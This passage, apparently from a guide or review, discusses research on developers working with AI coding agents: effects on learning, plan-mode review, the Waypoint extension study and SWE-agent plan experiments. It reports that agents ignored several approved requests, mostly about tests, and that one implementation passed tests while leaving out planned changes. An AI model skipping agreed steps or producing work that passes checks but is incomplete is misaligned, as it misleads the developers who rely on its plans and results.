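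But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign these habits at random. People who ask why code works may learn more with any tool, and two people are far too few to show that asking questions afterwards leads to a score of 86%. The comparison between the two randomly assigned halves is much stronger evidence than the table.

The experiment also tested chat, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm to learning, because the developer no longer has to think about what to ask at each step. That seems likely for someone who hands over the whole task and reads only the final message, but less clear for someone who uses the time saved to study the result. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later.

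In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't stop people from using AI, but the major in-person contests forbid it. The results are consistent with those contests screening out people who let AI solve their practice problems, while still admitting those who use it to help them practise. Two programmers can produce equally good work with AI but differ greatly in skill, and a manager who looks only at merged changes may not notice.

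Junior developers may gain the most output from agents and be the least prepared to judge it. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found larger increases in merged pull requests among more junior engineers than among mid-level ones in weeks when they used terminal agents. In the accompanying survey, one developer worried about how junior colleagues would learn to tell when an agent's output isn't good enough.

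### Approving a plan before any code exists

A developer can also review an agent's intentions before it writes anything. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a plan mode for this:

1. The developer describes the change.
2. The agent reads the relevant code but doesn't edit it.
3. It writes a plan that names the files it would change and how.
4. The developer asks questions, requests revisions or approves the plan.
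5. After approval, the agent makes the change.

For the missing cent, a bad plan might look like this:

```
Goal: the $4.25 mug with 10% off should cost $3.83.
Assumption: only the checkout total is wrong.
Change: recalculate the price in checkout.py, rounding half a cent up.
Check: the checkout test passes.
```

A developer who knows that invoices must match the checkout can reject the second line of the plan in a few seconds. Finding the same mistake in a finished diff would take longer, because the assumption doesn't appear there. But the plan looks reasonable to a developer who doesn't know that invoices must match.

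Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they review plans. Six skimmed the plans or limited their time on them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later. But another said they barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the plan. A developer who does both never examines the change properly.

Some problems were impossible to see in the plan. In one case, an agent proposed a library that couldn't work because of a network restriction described only in another team's wiki.

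### What happened when plans were easier to question

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a VS Code extension, to make such problems easier to spot. It has the agent list its assumptions with the evidence for each, point out its important decisions, and state how it will check the result. The developer can comment on any part of the plan, reject an assumption or add a check, and the agent then revises the plan.

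The Waypoint study had 16 participants, most with five years of professional experience or less. Each participant planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Both features were for an open-source bookmark manager that none of the participants knew. Agents later carried out all 32 approved plans without further help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
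|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Participants' comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Of these, about tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Of these, about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Agreed requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for the agent to write the code | 15.0 min | 21.7 min |
| Average cost of writing the code | $3.29 | $4.15 |

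With Waypoint, people asked for more tests and corrected more of the planned behaviour, and the agents did more of what they had said they would do. After ordinary planning, agents ignored seven requests, six of them about tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, so approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

The extra review took almost ten minutes. If the developer is busy the whole time, that costs about $16 at $100 an hour, far more than the extra 86 cents for writing the code. But the developer spent some of that time waiting for the agent to revise the plan, so the cost is probably lower.

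The benefit of the ten minutes is harder to determine. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, and so did 16 that agents produced without any plan. But the tests didn't cover the visible interface, and one implementation passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. A reviewer could catch that omission by comparing the result with the plan, which is a good reason to keep the plan after the code is finished.

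Waypoint also made people more willing to let the agent go ahead, and 15 of the 16 said it helped them better understand what the agent would do. They did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan, but with only three questions and 16 people, the quiz could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, a clear layout can make people more confident without teaching them much, and this experiment provides stronger evidence that Waypoint increased confidence than that it improved understanding.

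Felder and colleagues tested their own tool, which changed several things at once, including the instructions for writing the code. Those instructions may have contributed as much as better review did to the larger number of tests.

### When a plan helps the agent

Plans also affect the agent's own work. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models, though Felder and colleagues cite the study as having 16,991 runs. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix it and then check the fix. The researchers also tried removing the plan, dropping or adding a step, changing the order, and repeating the plan every five steps.

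All four models solved more issues on SWE-bench Verified with the standard plan than with none. Two of them, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, solved only slightly fewer without it, because they mostly worked that way anyway. Repeating the plan also helped, probably because the original instructions have less influence once the prompt fills up with files and error messages.

A poor plan could be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out the final check, since it had less chance to detect and correct a bad fix. Even adding a sensible step, running the existing tests at the start, made DeepSeek-V3 perform worse, perhaps because the long output diverted it to problems with the test setup.

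Changing the plan could also disrupt a model's tool use. When the step for reproducing the fault was removed, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 issues, which led to repeated errors that eventually ended the runs. It did the same on 413 issues when the plan added a final summary of the changes, a step that had little effect on the other three models. Current models may handle a changed plan better.

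Each model solved some issues only without the standard plan, although many of those differences were due to chance. In the cases the researchers examined, the agent had followed the plan and written a faulty test to reproduce the problem, then kept changing its fix to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and got the fix right.

These plans were general routines in the agent's instructions, and no developer had reviewed them for a particular task. The results are therefore little evidence of how much a developer's approval improves a plan, but they are a reason to be careful about dictating steps. In the web shop, the developer can confidently require that invoices, refunds and checkout all show the same total, while the agent may be better placed to work out which file to change first.
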